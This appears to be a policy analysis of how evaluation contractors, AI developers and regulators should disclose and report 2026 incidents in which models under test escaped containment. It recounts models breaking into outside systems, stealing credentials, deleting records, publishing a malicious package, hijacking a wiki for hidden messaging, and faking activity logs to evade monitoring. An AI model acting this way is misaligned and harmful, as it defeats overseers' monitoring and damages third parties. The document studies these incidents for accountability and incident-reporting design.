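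A flaw can affect many companies if they all build the same chip or code into their products. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who handle such cases, covers this situation in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, lists the guidelines' six principles on a page of the same title. They say companies should set up processes and relationships in advance, communicate clearly and consistently, build trust, minimise exposure, respond quickly to early disclosure, and use a coordinator when appropriate.

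Evaluation contractors could easily overlook the advice on early disclosure. Any client may publish before the others are ready, as Anthropic did three days after notifying Irregular, so a contractor should have a short statement ready.

An earlier draft, FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination* (2016), listed cases ranging from a flaw with no affected users to one that becomes public or is exploited before the vendor knows about it. If an engineer finds an open connection before any test has run, it is like a flaw with no affected users. The fault at Irregular was at the other extreme, because models had used it for months before the company knew about it.

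Meltdown and Spectre show what can happen to companies left out of an embargo. These processor flaws let a program read data it should not have been able to see. Project Zero reported them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the public learned of them 216 days later, on 3 January 2018. Project Zero counts this as one of 10 exceptions to its deadlines in 2,103 cases.

Some of the delay was justified, because the chip makers could not solve the problem alone and the companies behind the major operating systems needed time to change how their software handled memory. Large cloud companies also prepared, but smaller ones and some operating-system projects, such as OpenBSD, had no warning. Intel later told members of the US Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's cyber response team, before the flaws became public. The news came out about a week earlier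 than planned, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and began to guess the reason. By then, companies inside the embargo had done much of the work, but those outside it had to start when attackers could also read about the flaws.

Project Zero now declines by default to share its reports with third parties, even those the flaw affects. It has found that sharing under embargo leads to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre involved a leak and questionable decisions about whom to include.

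Some companies were told first because they had to build the fix. An evaluation contractor's clients usually have no fix to build, so the contractor has no similar reason to tell any of them first. The clients are also competitors, and one that hears a week early can recheck its model before release and prepare a public statement while a rival still relies on a faulty test. The contractor should therefore send the first notice to every affected client at the same time. If it has more to tell a client with a confirmed incident, it can do so in a second message.

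### What a CVE entry records

A CVE entry describes a flaw in a product. It must include the name of at least one affected product, the type or cause of the flaw, and a link to a public source. It does not have to include which customers used the product, whom an attacker harmed or what the attacker took. If Irregular's fault had received an entry, OpenAI could have learned that the fault existed, but not whether one of its own models had escaped.

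Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The table applies the relevant rules to Irregular's open connection.

| Rule | Effect on an entry for Irregular's fault |
|---|---|
| An authority must not decide solely on the type of technology, such as cloud or AI | Helps, since a hosted AI test platform can qualify |
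| A record that covers only fully hosted services must carry a tag that marks it as such | Neutral |
| An authority should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities | Helps if internet access was on by default |
| It should not do so for well-documented or commonly understood changes that an authorised user makes to the defaults | Hurts if an engineer switched internet access on |
| It should publish and assign an identifier if people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk | Helps, since clients needed to search their transcripts |
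| It should not assign one for a product that was never publicly available | Probably hurts |

Published accounts do not show whether the internet connection was open by default. Lahav said that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls, which suggests that the connection was open unless someone closed it. That looks like an insecure default. But Sabin's source said that the tests typically had internet access. If an engineer had turned on access for that reason, the setting was an ordinary choice, and the mistake was using it for a test that was supposed to be sealed.

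The rule on public availability is a bigger obstacle. The rules do not define "publicly available", but a test environment that only a few contracted clients have ever used looks more like a private system. Irregular sells testing to AI developers, however, and one could argue that a service any developer can buy is publicly available.

An entry was therefore possible but unlikely. Most of these rules say "should", which leaves room for judgement, and an authority that cannot reach a clear decision is supposed to favour assigning an identifier. Irregular could not have prevented an entry just by ignoring a request. Once a flaw is public, a higher-level CVE body has to consider it if the authority with the first right to decide refuses or does not respond within 72 hours. A request in July would have come under the previous version of the rules, which had less guidance on default settings.

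Other parts of the Irregular case fit even less well. The invented company name that matched a real domain was a mistake in one scenario's text, which is hard to describe as a weakness in a product. Weaknesses that a contractor plants in its practice machines purely for research cannot have entries, because the rules exclude flaws created deliberately for that purpose.

An entry would not have helped Irregular's clients much, but a shared identifier could have. Constantin complained that four separate announcements made one supplier's problem look like four. A contractor doesn't need anyone's permission to give a fault an incident number and ask each client to quote it. If Irregular had done so, readers could have seen at once which announcements belonged together and which of Anthropic's incidents Irregular attributed to the same fault.

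### Reporting one AI flaw to several developers

AI models from different companies often share weaknesses. A prompt that gets around one model's safeguards may well work on another's, but the person who finds it tends to tell only one developer, or none. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors, proposes a way to change this. Longpre and Appel (2025) announced the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

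"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", a 2025 paper, recommends that researchers file standard AI flaw reports. A report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy that it violates. Since a model may misbehave only some of the time, the paper also recommends including how often the bad output appears. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies concerned, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would also set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it.

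The proposal is mainly for independent researchers, whom developers might sue or ban for probing their systems. Under the proposal, a firm like Irregular would count as a second-party evaluator because it works under contract. Such a firm needs less legal protection, since its clients have asked it to carry out attacks. But it faces the same problem of getting one report to several competing developers.

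*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Eight coordinated with other organisations in some way, and only three let people report anonymously. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, so a report written for one developer was of little use for another. After consulting 49 experts, the team built a single working form with up to 30 questions, six of them required. It produces a report in a standard format that the sender can direct to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

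Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released FLARE-AI on 1 July, about four weeks before the Irregular incidents became public. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* calls it a demo and says that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly. Reports can go to CERT/CC, whose staff will review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

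The FLARE-AI form would be more useful to a client than to the contractor when the client finds a fault and the contractor denies it or fails to answer. The contractor could reach its own clients without the form, and should not put their transcripts into a shared reporting system. The client may not know who else uses the contractor, and so may be unable to warn them. Firm B, a SolarWinds customer, was in this position in 2020. CERT/CC could ask the supplier again and set a publication date, but it could not force the supplier to tell the truth.

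A second proposal, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), came out on 4 August 2026, during the Irregular disclosures. It invited comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), and its drafters include staff from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. The exchange would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, make sure affected organisations hear about them, and publish the lessons. Participating companies would also have to preserve detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

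SAFE is closer to what evaluation clients need because it covers failures in the whole system around a model, including the runtime environment and suppliers. It also covers near misses, which the US banking regulators chose to leave out. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would give members 72 hours to notify customers, and Irregular can run an entire pre-release evaluation in that time. The drafters presumably had larger companies with thousands of customers in mind.

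The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, already has categories for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It defines vulnerabilities as exploitable flaws that compromise AI models, such as ways around their safeguards. An open connection in a contractor's test environment doesn't obviously count, because the flaw is in the environment rather than the model.

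### When the reason for an embargo runs out

An embargo is justified while other people remain exposed to attack and cannot yet protect themselves. If the only fault is a contractor's own network setting, that exposure ends when the contractor changes the setting. Lahav said that Irregular corrected its problem the same day. After that, criminals could not exploit the open connection even if they read about it, so Irregular did not need an embargo to keep the fault itself secret.

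The Artifactory flaw behind the July escape at OpenAI was different, because only the software's maker could patch it. OpenAI's first post on 21 July described the software without naming it. A week later, OpenAI named Artifactory and said it had also reported other flaws that its models had found in the software during the review. A contractor that discovered an escape of this kind would have to share the technical details only with the vendor for a while. It could still tell clients immediately that a model had escaped through third-party software and that their tests had been stopped.

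A similar problem arises if clients run copies of the contractor's environment on their own machines. The contractor can't close the connection there, so the clients need enough detail to close it themselves before the contractor publishes.

The systems that a model broke into may also remain vulnerable for weeks after the contractor has fixed its own fault. In the Irregular incidents, the models got in through weak passwords and similar lapses, which anyone could exploit after learning where to look. The contractor and its clients therefore need to withhold the victim's identity, the method of entry and any stolen credentials until the owner has repaired the system. They can still disclose the fault in the test environment. Anthropic published its July report without identifying any victims, while it was still trying to reach one of them.

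A fixed deadline makes less sense for these details. CERT/CC publishes an unfixed flaw after 45 days partly because other users of the product need to defend themselves. If the flaw is one company's weak password, no other users need that information, and publishing it mostly helps attackers. The contractor should keep trying to reach the owner and leave the details out of its public account for as long as necessary.

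### A timetable for contractors

The table adapts the practice to a containment failure that the contractor can close itself. Days count from when it confirms the fault.

| When | What the contractor does | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| On reasonable suspicion | Pauses all tests in the environment and preserves the logs | Clients with tests under way learn that they have stopped, and why |
| Within 24 hours of confirming the fault | Closes the connection and gives the fault an incident number | Every affected client gets the first notice at the same time |
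| Days 2 to 7 | Searches each client's runs, and checks that the environment is sealed before restarting tests | Each client learns what the search of its own runs has found so far |
| Day 7, if a model acted on outside systems | Publishes a short record | The public learns what the fault was, when it was open, and how many clients were exposed or have confirmed incidents |
| Day 45 | Publishes a fuller account, or its first if no model is known to have acted on outside systems | The public learns the cause, the corrected numbers and what has changed |

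The seven-day limit comes from Project Zero's limit for flaws under attack, and the 45-day limit comes from CERT/CC's ordinary one. Software vendors use that time to write a patch, whereas a contractor would need it to search logs and contact victims. Seven days will often be too short for a complete search, so the first record has to be provisional. If a client publishes sooner, the contractor should publish its own record the same day.

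If Irregular had followed this timetable after confirming the fault on 27 July, it would have told every affected client by 28 July, a day before OpenAI actually heard. Its public record would have appeared on 3 August, one day before OpenAI's account. Readers would then have known how many clients had confirmed incidents, so they could not have mistaken the three named developers for the full list.

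Pausing every test causes the most disruption. A developer days away from a release may lose its slot, perhaps because of a false alarm. But the contractor can often check for an open connection within hours, and it needs to stop only the tests that use the suspect environment. A developer that cannot wait could ask for its tests to run in a separate environment, once the contractor has verified that the separate environment is sealed.

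The client counts could also reveal which clients were affected. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so reporters who saw four confirmed incidents in a public record would probably guess the companies correctly. A contractor could give a range or leave out the count of confirmed incidents until day 45. That would protect a client for a few weeks, but readers again couldn't tell whether the developers already named were the only ones.

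## Reporting to regulators

A contractor could tell every affected client within a day without any government learning of the failure. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all have laws on reporting AI incidents, but they put the duty on the company that develops the model, not on evaluation contractors. Under the three state laws, the developers probably didn't have to report anything either, because those laws define a reportable incident too narrowly to cover what the models did in Irregular's tests.

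### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A firm that only tests other companies' models is not a frontier developer.

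It is not always clear which AI companies are covered. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. Others have probably crossed the computing power threshold since, but companies rarely publish how much they use.

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". The bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists four kinds:

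1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
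3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

According to the committee, amendments meant to address opponents' concerns narrowed the bill. They limited some of these categories to incidents that cause harm and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

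Under the section of the Act that Counsel Stack reproduces, the developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that breaks the Act's rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

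The reporting duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" the developer's own frontier models, so it should not matter that a contractor ran the test. But the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the section does not specify whether a contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's. If it doesn't, a contractor that does not tell its client about an incident also keeps the client's deadline from starting.

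The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not have to name the contractor that ran the test. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but the Act doesn't require it to. That is a weakness, given that Anthropic's first public account of the Opus 4.7 incident left out the deleted records.

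Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the section does not mention other developers or victims. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information. A reader of that report might learn how many incidents the office had reviewed, but not that several involved the same contractor.

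Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the law is working. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### Testing the 2026 incidents against the definition

The table applies the definition to OpenAI's escape and to the incidents in Irregular's tests.

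| What the definition requires | OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Incidents in Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights that causes death or injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, the damage was far too small | No, the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt | No, nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Probably | Probably not, since the connection was already open |
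| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit that deception | Probably, since the test was of hacking | Probably, for the same reason |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputable | Doubtful |

An incident has to meet only one of the first three requirements to be reportable. The last three belong together, and it has to meet all of them.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the same elements to the Hugging Face incident in July. They thought the incident may have met one or more parts of the fourth category, but found it far less clear that it met them all. On deception, they noted that nobody had yet published whether the models tried to hide what they were doing.

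In late August, METR found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, had already told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office also told Mission Local that the Act was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is a fair description of the Act, but it does not explain which part of the threshold the hack failed to meet.

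The element in doubt was probably increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered it the hardest to satisfy, because the incident did limited financial damage and injured nobody, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to increase that risk. I think one can also reasonably argue that the incident met it, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and OpenAI's models did both. A developer could still argue in good faith that a break-in at one company falls far short of a billion dollars in damage.

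The Act's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the fourth category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion by reporting that the Act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. Irregular's capture-the-flag tests had the same purpose, so they wouldn't be exempt either.

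The fourth category covers only deception of the developer, so it excludes the incidents in Irregular's tests. Going through an open connection is not deceiving the developer, even if the model should have known better. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 did deceive people, but they were outsiders. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents, which seems right given the law's wording.

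Under a wider definition, each company would have had to report within 15 days of learning of its incidents. Based on when each is known to have learned of them, the deadlines would have been 8 August for Anthropic, 13 August for OpenAI, about 15 August for Google and later that month for Meta. California would then have known about the incidents at all four developers several weeks before the public heard about Google's.

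Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous areas and security failures, even if nobody has been harmed yet. They point out that a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or shows a greater risk until someone investigates it. To limit the extra burden, they propose a simple notice first and a fuller report later, with longer deadlines for less urgent incidents. A containment failure in a contractor's environment would fit this scheme well.

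Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported on 24 August that OpenAI wanted the state to toughen SB 53, which the company had once opposed. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An order to state agencies does not by itself change SB 53's definition of an incident.

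### When an evaluator reports without having to

An evaluation contractor can still report to California voluntarily. SB 53 requires the state to accept reports from members of the public, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where they can file confidentially. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

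A contractor that used the portal would be taking a commercial risk. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making a report or taking part in a government investigation. The bill's whistleblower provisions once covered contractors, but the legislature removed that coverage. California's general whistleblower law protects only employees.

The omission is odd, since AI companies often hire contractors to do the work that uncovers dangerous behaviour. Losing even one large client would hurt a firm the size of Irregular, and SB 53 doesn't stop a client from taking its next test elsewhere because the contractor reported to the state. Even a strong protection would be hard to enforce, because a client can always give another reason for not renewing a contract. But if the law required contractors to report, they could at least tell an angry client that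 they had no choice.

Two newer California laws, which Newsom signed in September 2026, deal directly with outside assessors (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). SB 813 has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, with a date of 1 January 2028. AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling or conducting the audits it covers. A firm like Irregular would need to register if its tests count as covered audits. The state would then have a list of evaluators on which it could later impose a duty to report.

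### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena found that both laws define the term exactly as California does, so the 2026 incidents have the same reporting status in all three states. A shorter deadline in one state would make no difference, because a deadline applies only to incidents that the definition covers.

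Three state laws could make a shared fault harder to see. A developer covered by all three might report the same incident three times, while two developers with the same contractor might write such different descriptions of it that nobody connects them. Arnold and Llerena also criticise limits on what some states may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. They worry that useful information could stay with an Illinois agency that has little power to act on it.

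### The EU AI Act

The EU's duty is broader, but it also falls on the developer, which the AI Act calls the provider. A contractor does not become a model's provider by testing it. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes Article 55(1)(c), which applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities.

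A voluntary Code of Practice sets firmer deadlines for its signatories. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the code allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, a full signatory, learned of its incident at Irregular on 29 July, so the five-day deadline would have fallen on 3 August and the 15-day deadline on 13 August.

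It is unclear whether either deadline applied. A model's attack on somebody else's website is a cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense, but the code may mainly cover breaches of the developer's own security. The harm also has to be serious. Opus 4.7 took users' private chats and deleted records, which is more likely to count as serious harm to rights or property than using credentials on a site with no known effects elsewhere. A scan of 9,000 addresses that harmed nobody would be much less likely to count.

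Unreleased models create a more awkward gap for evaluation contractors. The Next Web notes that Article 55's duties begin once a provider places a model on the market, but developers hire contractors largely to test models before then. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was unreleased at the time of its incident, and Anthropic's third incident in July involved an unreleased research model. A provider could argue that neither incident was reportable when it happened, even though the victim suffered the same damage as it would have from a released model.

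Lawyers disagree about how far this argument goes. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was also unreleased, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable. They warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach.

OpenAI also filed a report about a separate incident in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. A Commission spokesperson confirmed receipt of the report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Outside researchers found the takeover after monitoring had failed to catch it, which shows a limit of relying on providers to report, since they can't report an incident until they know about it.

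The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If several providers reported similar incidents, the office could ask each of them which contractor had run the test, but it would first have to suspect a connection.

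### Federal law and the CIRCIA rule

No US federal law generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the incident involves a data breach, matters to investors, harms consumers or falls under a rule for a particular industry (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters, 16 September 2026).

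Companies with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A break-in at a small website is unlikely to be material to investors in Google's parent company or Meta. Irregular is privately owned, so the rule doesn't apply to it. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead consumers, for example by hiding known security weaknesses, but this power doesn't require companies to report incidents.

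A separate law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will require companies in 16 sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must first write the detailed rule, and it has repeatedly missed its dates. Congress wanted the final rule by autumn 2025. CISA later aimed for May 2026, and then for September, as Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported in July. The rule was still unfinished on 21 September, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026).

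An evaluation contractor probably would not have to report a containment failure under CIRCIA, even with the rule in force. It would first have to count as a covered company in one of the 16 sectors. The larger obstacle is that the rule applies to victims. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it as requiring companies to report when they "become victims of cybersecurity incidents". Models under test used Irregular's connection to attack others, but nobody attacked Irregular itself.

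A harmed third party might have to report if it were in a covered sector and the damage were substantial, but it could report only once it knew about the attack. If an outsider broke into the contractor's systems and stole a client's model, the contractor would be the victim, and the rule would fit much better.

### The federal bills of autumn 2026

Members of Congress floated several proposals that autumn, and published descriptions of them concern AI companies rather than evaluators.

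The bill closest to incident reporting would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. It would fill part of the gap left by SB 53 by requiring reports even when no one has been hurt. But a model that goes through an open connection may not be evading human oversight, so the bill might not cover the Irregular incidents either, depending on its final wording.

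Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that Senate negotiators were also debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer would struggle to prove this without explaining how it supervises its evaluation contractors, so the duty might affect contractors indirectly, but it would not require anyone to report a particular incident. Separately, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, according to LaCasse.

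The legal position has changed little since the Reuters explainer. The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary. On 10 November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still described the federal government as grappling with questions that California had begun to answer. It added that California itself needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

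If Congress passes a reporting law, it could replace California's in practice. SB 53 lets the state designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter requirements, and a developer may then comply with that law instead. If the federal law also left out evaluators, the gap would remain even if developers switched to it.

### Should the developer, the contractor or both report?

Lawmakers have so far required the developer, rather than the contractor, to report. The developer has the model, can explain how it behaved, and is usually much larger than the contractor. It also decides whether to release the model, which is what most regulators care about. The developer would have to report incidents in its own tests anyway, so covering contractor-run tests doesn't require a new reporting system.

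This leaves the contractor unsupervised, and the regulator has to work out for itself that several reports have a common cause. In 2026, a regulator might have received one report about a website with an unlucky name, another about a malicious software package and a third about guessed passwords. Exposed clients would have reported nothing, because their models had not been involved in any known incident.

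A regulator could ask every developer to name the contractor and the test environment on the form, then look for matches across reports. This would take little effort and is worth doing under any system. But the regulator would need at least two reports to find a match, and it still wouldn't know how many other clients had used the environment.

A duty on the contractor alone would solve that problem. One report could describe the fault, give the dates it was open and list every client whose tests ran with it. The regulator could then question a client that had found nothing or had not looked. But the contractor may not have the model's reasoning or know what the developer told the model to do. Incidents in a developer's own tests, like the one at Hugging Face, would go unreported. A developer might even move risky tests in-house to avoid the reports, which would make those tests less independent.

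The contractor would also be reporting on the companies that pay it. Protecting the contractor from retaliation would help, as would having it report mainly on its own environment and leave judgements about the model to the developer.

Requiring reports from both the contractor and the affected developers seems best to me. The obvious objection is duplication. A fault that affected four developers would produce five reports, which might differ on dates or damage, and a small contractor would spend time on forms when it should be searching logs.

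Evidence from other industries suggests that duplicate reports are often useful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine safety-critical industries and cites a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. That study estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of these collisions. Staff of the regulator's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that other sources had already submitted.

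Those are modest gains, and a bird strike is much easier to notice than one bad run in 23,500. The case for a second reporter should be stronger for evaluations, because the contractor and the developer hold different records.

Requiring both the contractor and its clients to report would give the regulator a better chance to spot a common cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two clients have confirmed incidents and each has a 70% chance of discovering and reporting its own. If all the chances are independent, the regulator receives both clients' reports, and so can compare them, 49% of the time. If only the contractor reports, also with a 70% chance, and lists all its clients, the regulator can connect the incidents 70% of the time. If all three must report, this rises to about 85%, because the regulator misses the connection only when the contractor and at least one client both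 fail to report. The benefit would be smaller if discoveries tend to come together, as they did in July after Anthropic's review.

The contractor's report should cover the fault, the period it was open, the clients exposed and whether the contractor has notified them. The developer's should cover what its model did, whom it harmed and what the developer has changed. If both quote the contractor's incident number, the regulator can match the two reports without comparing descriptions. The contractor should notify its clients first and send the regulator a short initial report straight afterwards.

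Regulators will also have to decide whether the reports are meant to help the industry learn or to punish those responsible. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely manage both, because people report less when they fear a fine. California illustrates the difficulty. By 16 November its attorney general had sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). OpenAI had publicly disclosed its role in the hack, even though the state itself believed the company did not have to report it.

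A contractor deciding whether to report voluntarily will consider the risk of a lawsuit, even if the lawsuit would be justified. A legal duty to report removes that choice, but contractors would still be tempted to avoid finding incidents. Lawmakers could reduce this temptation by penalizing a failure to search or report more heavily than an honest mistake that the contractor reported promptly. They should not promise immunity for the underlying conduct, because a contractor could then carelessly leave a connection open and avoid any penalty by reporting it.

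## Telling the people harmed, and the public

A report to a regulator does not help a company that does not know someone took its passwords. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that two of the three organisations Anthropic contacted in July had not detected the intrusions.

A model cannot reuse a stolen password once its run has ended, but copies of what it took may remain. Claude Mythos 5 sent the security company's credentials to a collection point it had set up, according to Anthropic, and anyone who found them there might have been able to use them. Criminals could also use the weak passwords that let the models in. A victim whose records a model deleted has another reason to want early notice, because many companies overwrite their backups after a few weeks or months.

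### What a victim needs to know

Unlike a client, a victim has no test records to search. It needs to know what happened on its systems in enough detail to repair them.

| What the notice should give | What the victim can do with it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, times and the internet addresses the model used | Find the activity in its own logs | Contractor |
| Systems and accounts the model reached | Isolate and inspect them | Contractor and client |
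| Which passwords and keys it took | Replace them | Client, from the transcript |
| Data it copied, changed or deleted | Restore the data and work out whether it must notify its own users | Client, from the transcript |
| Anything it left behind, such as new accounts or software | Remove it | Client, from the transcript |
| A named contact whom the victim can check independently | Confirm that the notice is real and ask questions | Whoever sends it |

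The notice should list the accounts whose passwords were stolen but not the passwords themselves, since an intruder might still be reading the victim's email. It should also say who holds copies of the victim's data and when they will delete those copies. The victim may want the deletion delayed, because the transcript could be its best evidence of what happened.

The contractor and the client have to combine their records before either can send a complete notice, but they should contact victims before then, because a phone call is enough warning for a victim to change its passwords.

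### Victims who are hard to find

Small websites often have no security team and may list an email address that nobody reads. Stock and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, tried to warn the operators of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. The operators received only 2,064 (5.8%) of the 35,832 reports sent. When someone read a report, the site was fixed about 40% of the time. Those messages were automated, whereas a contractor with one victim can telephone, write to the company's registered office or ask the web host to pass on a message. But an unanswered email is clearly poor evidence that the victim knows.

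The owners of machines that ran Mythos 5's package are harder to trace. PyPI lets people download software without an account, so it may not have the names of those who downloaded the package. Anthropic told the PyPI team about the package and shared technical details for identifying the attack. Some of the 14 systems whose owners Anthropic has not described were probably malware scanners, since Anthropic says several scanners installed the package. The owner of a scanner that runs suspicious code in isolation may have nothing to repair. But the security company's scanner exposed working credentials, apparently because the company treated PyPI packages as safe to install.

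AISI had an easier task after its July exercise because much of the activity took place on GitHub, a code-sharing site whose users have accounts. AISI told GitHub before publishing anything, and the two worked together to remove what the model had left behind and notify the users it had interacted with.

If no platform can identify the victims, a public notice may be the only way to reach them. It would give the package's name, the hour it was available and what the code did, so that anyone could search their own systems for it. The third model in Anthropic's July report scanned about 9,000 internet addresses, but their owners don't need a similar warning. Strangers scan almost every public address constantly, and most owners wouldn't need to do anything about one more scan.

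### The duty of someone who has created a danger

US law generally doesn't require people to warn strangers about a danger unless they helped create it. The usual statements of this rule come from the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts don't have to follow the Restatements, but they often do.

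Section 321 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies when someone realises, or should realise, that their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm to another person. They must take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if the act seemed safe at the time. For example, someone who lends a friend a car and then learns that the steering is faulty must warn the friend. Section 39 of the Restatement (Third) similarly requires people to take reasonable care to prevent or minimise harm when their earlier conduct, even if nobody was at fault, creates a continuing risk of physical harm of a kind characteristic of that conduct.

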